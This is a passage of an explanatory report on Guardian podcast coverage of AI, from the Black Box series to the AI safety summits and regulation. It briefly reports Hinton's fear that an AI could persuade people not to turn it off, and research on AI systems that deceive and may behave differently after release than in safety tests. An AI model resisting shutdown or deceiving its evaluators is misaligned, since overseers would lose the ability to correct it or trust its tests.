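Ten months after Hern's interview, Safi told Hinton's story again at greater length in "The connectionists", the 39-minute first episode of *Black Box*, which went out in the *Today in Focus* feed on 8 March 2024. Connectionism is the idea that networks of simple units can explain how minds work. According to the episode descriptions, Hinton set out to understand the brain and ended up helping to invent a technology that its makers don't fully understand either. In engineering, a black box is a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Safi applies the term to both the human brain and the artificial one.

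The episodes that follow are mostly about what people were already doing with AI:

| Episode | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2. The hunt for ClothOff | Who was behind an app that made fake pornographic images | 45 minutes |
| 3. Repocalypse now | Replika, a companion app that millions of people downloaded, and the backlash against it | 34 minutes |
| 4. Bing and I | A man who turned to a chatbot after his wife's cancer diagnosis, and a system that detects cancer early | 42 minutes |
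| 5. The white mask | Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested for a crime he had not committed | 36 minutes |
| 6. Shut it down? | Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for decades | 41 minutes |

The series therefore opens and closes with extinction warnings, and in between it covers people whom AI has already hurt or helped. This order partly answers the critics, because a listener who comes for Hinton also hears about Williams.

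The idea of a black box connects these stories only loosely. It fits the Williams case fairly well. Face recognition software had matched a still from a shop's security camera to his driving licence photograph, and such software can't give an officer reasons the way a witness can. But the police still chose to treat the match as grounds for an arrest. The idea fits the ClothOff episode less well. Making fake naked pictures of real girls is clearly wrong, however the software works, and the main mystery was who ran the app, which Safi spent six months trying to establish.

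Fiona McCann reached a similar view in her Irish Times review of *Black Box*, the fullest review of the series. She suggested that the villains may be the people who abuse the machines or "cut corners with them", not the machines themselves. She was writing after hearing only five episodes, before Yudkowsky put the opposite case. McCann praised Safi's research and storytelling, which she thought took the series beyond prophecies of doom, but she found it so disturbing that a listener "may never sit comfortably again".

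She quoted his opening line, that people alive now are the last who will remember life before machines could learn, and called it "staggering". It is an exaggeration, since researchers, including Hinton, had been building programs that learn for decades.

The Church Times' *Podcast review* (2025) concentrated on "Bing and I". The reviewer, whose office leads people to expect guidance and companionship, noted that a chatbot is available at any hour with "simulated infinite patience", and wondered whether AI had become a "pop-up priest". The reviewer counted seven parts and listed "The connectionists" second, probably because a short introductory episode came first.

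Neither reviewer found much fault. Apple named the series one of its favourites of 2024, and Apple listeners gave it five stars, although from only 47 ratings. One fair criticism is that striking individual stories don't show how common such cases are. *Today in Focus* repeated episodes from the series in August 2024, probably including "Repocalypse now".

### The sequel: people and their chatbots

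The 2026 sequel takes up the subject of the Replika and Bing episodes. The Guardian released all six parts on 3 September. In the first part, *Black Box: The Chatbots* (Safi, 2026) investigates what some people call "AI psychosis". Hundreds of people around the world have come to believe they made extraordinary scientific discoveries with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others say their AI has "awakened". The second part is about Jon Ganz, a Virginia man who was rebuilding his life after more than two decades in prison when Google invited him to try Gemini. His wife, Rachel, believes the invitation changed their lives forever.

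Hundreds of cases would be a tiny proportion of more than a billion users, but these are only the cases that have come to light. In the third part, Safi looks for the cause of the delusions, starting with the first chatbot and its strange effect on the people who used it. He also includes people who found support in a chatbot. The fourth part, "Life Raft", features a woman struggling to leave a relationship and a man desperate to stop drinking.

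These stories also bear on Hinton's fear that an AI system might persuade people not to turn it off. He said in 2025 that language models were already "very good at persuading people to do things", and a growing body of research finds that chatbots can be at least as persuasive as people, according to WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. The people in Safi's first episode lost touch with reality without any sign that a chatbot had a plan, which suggests that persuasive AI can do serious damage well before it can seek power.

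For the last episode, Safi spent an afternoon at a Texas ranch with Michael Samadi, a millionaire businessman planning a civil rights movement for AI systems, and met Samadi's chatbots. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine had seemed almost alone in his concern for a chatbot.

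## How Guardian podcasts covered the AI safety summits and regulation

In the autumn of 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, invited governments and technology companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the kind of dangers Hinton had described in May. Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and India. *Today in Focus* made an episode about the Bletchley summit, and *Science Weekly* covered those in Seoul and Paris.

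### Bletchley Park, November 2023

On 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a round-up from a British campaign group, the text started with the existing uses and harms of AI and then turned to "frontier AI", the British government's term for systems that could exceed the most advanced ones of the day. The signatories agreed to identify risks that worried them all and to each build their own "risk-based policies".

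The declaration covered both present and future dangers, so journalists could summarise it quite differently. The BBC's *Rishi Sunak*, a news report from the first day, mentioned breaches of privacy and lost jobs. The Week's *When Rishi met Elon* said governments had acknowledged "potentially catastrophic risks".

Sunak told the BBC that AI firms could not "mark their own homework". The next day he announced that "like-minded governments", which probably excluded China, would be able to test the models of eight leading technology companies before release. The agreement was not a law, so a company could withhold a model without committing an offence. Britain and the US also each announced an AI safety institute. In *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together*, a GZERO Media commentator was surprised that the two countries didn't set up a joint institute, but counted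 the institutes among the few concrete results.

Sunak was also keen to promote the industry. Connected by Data lists £100 million for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills among the announcements before the summit. It also lists a Telegraph report that Sunak would launch a chatbot to help people pay taxes and get their pensions. He finished the summit in conversation with Elon Musk, who predicted that AI would put an end to work.

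*Today in Focus* released "Is the AI safety summit already too late?" on the day the summit opened. The Guardian's episode list on Podm8 gives the date but no presenter or guest. The producers must have made most or all of the episode before the declaration came out, and the testing agreement came a day later. They evidently thought the subject mattered, because they covered it when they had little room. At least seven of the 20 episodes listed between 9 October and 3 November were about the war between Israel and Hamas, and this was the only one about AI.

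The title fits Hinton's view that AI was advancing faster than anyone's ability to control it. It would also suit the critics who wanted more attention to present harms, since a meeting about future systems comes too late for someone already jailed because of a faulty face recognition match.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, reported that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Separately, 27 countries and the EU committed to work on "severe risks" from AI.

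The companies' promises were more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, explaining how it would assess severe risks and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own level, and so was still largely judging its own safety.

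*Science Weekly* covered the summit a week later, when Alex Hern went through the AI news with Madeleine Finlay. According to The Guardian's listing, the episode lasted 19 minutes. It also covered a report from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, on how the technology could influence elections, and OpenAI's dispute with the actor Scarlett Johansson over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, which the episode's description wrongly calls a new chatbot. If Hern and Finlay divided their time equally between the three stories, they spent about six minutes on Seoul, which is hardly enough to explain what a safety framework is or who would check it.

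About two weeks before it covered the summit, the same podcast had given more time to one of the underlying risks. On 13 May, Ian Sample spent 15 minutes with Peter Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who studies existential risks from AI, discussing Park's analysis of AI systems that deceive. Such deception matters for the Seoul promises because it gives good reason to doubt companies' safety tests, which are reliable only if a model behaves the same way after release.

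*Today in Focus* had no episode on the Seoul summit. Rishi Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the summit's second day, and the programme released "Rishi Sunak's big election gamble", with Jonathan Freedland, under that date. Its other episodes on 21 and 22 May were about a possible arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu and the Russian advance on Kharkiv. Earlier that month it had covered technology, with Kari Paul discussing Tesla's troubles on 2 May and Blake Montgomery discussing children and smartphones on 13 May.

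The newspaper's reporters did cover the summit. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, told the Guardian there that big technology companies were drawing attention away from existential risk to delay meaningful regulation, and compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause and described the interview in its newsletter.

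Tegmark reversed the usual distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Both accusations could be true of the same company at different times, depending on which rules it wanted to avoid. Tegmark said that policymakers could and should deal with present harms and catastrophic risks together. The institute's lead on the summits, Imane Bello, was more positive than Tegmark about Seoul, calling it a success.

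### Paris, February 2025

France dropped the word "safety" from the name of the third meeting, the AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025. Sixty countries signed a declaration on "inclusive" AI, according to Chatham House's *After Paris* (2025), but Britain and the US refused. US vice-president JD Vance told the summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", as quoted in The Batch's *OpenAI Does Deep Research, Google Goes to War, Alibaba Answers DeepSeek*.

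The British government said that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain officially wanted a more substantial text, whereas the other country disliked the whole idea of international rules for AI.

Monocle (2025) told its radio listeners that the effort to agree on a common approach had failed. *The IDEMS Podcast* was more hopeful. In its episode *Paris AI Action Summit*, two data specialists considered whether the declaration marked a shift towards putting the benefit of society before commercial interests. The declaration had about twice as many signatories as the one at Bletchley, which gives the more hopeful view some support. But most of the leading AI companies are American. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group, spoke on Lawfare's podcast of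 the "scary vacuum" left when the US is silent on AI governance.

The *Science Weekly* episode came out on 5 February, five days before the summit began, so it could not cover any of this. In The Guardian's *DeepSeek, weapons and climate?* (2025), Dan Milmo told Finlay what would be at the top of the agenda. The description mentions the shock of DeepSeek's launch, fears of a new AI arms race and the technology's energy use. Finlay's programme also included young people from the Alan Turing Institute's Children's AI Summit, who explained their hopes and fears. They will live with the technology for longer than the leaders in Paris, and including them was probably a good way to bring ordinary people into a story about diplomacy.

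A preview like this episode is useful for explaining what governments will argue about, but a listener who relied on it would have missed the most important news from Paris, which was that two of the countries that had led the Bletchley process would not sign.

*Today in Focus* did not cover the summit that week. According to the Guardian's episode list, its subjects were Donald Trump's attack on diversity programmes, the nurse Lucy Letby, the Chagos Islands, cuts to American foreign aid and dating as a trans woman. Trump's name is in seven of the 20 titles from 29 January to 25 February, so Vance's speech would have fitted well with the programme's coverage of Washington. On 31 January it had covered DeepSeek, one of Milmo's subjects, in "How DeepSeek stunned the AI industry". As with Seoul, the daily podcast covered a product that people could try, and a fall in share prices, rather than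 a declaration.

### India, February 2026

The fourth summit, held in India, was the first in a developing economy. King's College London's *King's academics share priorities for global AI summit in India* collected its researchers' hopes beforehand, and several wanted the meeting to focus on whether AI was really useful. Elena Simperl, a professor of computer science, wrote that 2026 had to be the year when AI "proves its worth beyond the hype". The first International AI Safety Report, which reviewed the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, had grown out of the Bletchley summit, and a new edition came out a couple of weeks before the summit in India.

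The open listings show no episode about the India summit from either Guardian programme, though they are incomplete for that month. The entries visible in a late February copy of The Guardian's *Science Weekly* page cover other subjects, including a psychedelic treatment for depression, the death of Alexei Navalny and magnesium supplements. Specialist podcasts gave the summit far more time. Carnegie India, a research institute in Delhi, made a special series about it, and in one episode Singh and Cuéllar (2026) discussed what the summits since Bletchley had accomplished and where the gaps were.

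*Science Weekly* was still covering AI in September 2026, when it released a live conversation between Sample and Michael Safi about how chatbots are affecting people's minds. The Guardian lists it at 82 minutes, more than four times the length of the episode that included the Seoul summit.

### Voluntary promises and binding law

Neither *Science Weekly* description mentions regulation or the difference between a promise and a law, though Hern and Milmo may well have discussed both in the episodes. The difference matters because almost everything the summits produced was voluntary.

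Companies can make voluntary commitments quickly and across borders, which is how a Chinese company came to sign the same document as Google. Legislation usually takes years, and the systems it covers may be out of date by the time it applies. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a competitor gets ahead, and the Seoul commitments included no penalty and no regulator to enforce them. Companies that take safety seriously have the most to lose from this arrangement, since they bear costs that a less careful rival can avoid.

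Legislators have since made parts of the Seoul promises compulsory in some places. The EU's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025, and it requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks. The following month California passed a law that requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. This is close to what the 16 companies had promised, but the law adds fines for developers that don't comply. Each developer still writes its own framework, so the state can more easily punish a company for breaking its framework than for writing a weak one.

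Britain, which started the summits, has relied mainly on its AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI's *First AI Safety Summit* sums up Bletchley as an agreement on "the significance of advanced AI risks and the importance of testing". Three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. It still tests models but depends largely on the companies' cooperation to see them before release.

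Nearly three years after Sunak announced that governments would test models, Hinton was still asking American senators for independent evaluators. On 16 September 2026, Hern, by then The Economist's AI writer, was a guest on its daily podcast. The episode, *The end of the world is AI?*, examined whether a pause in AI development was feasible. An Economist article published the day before argued that AI could be made safer, but that it might be impossible to agree to do so.
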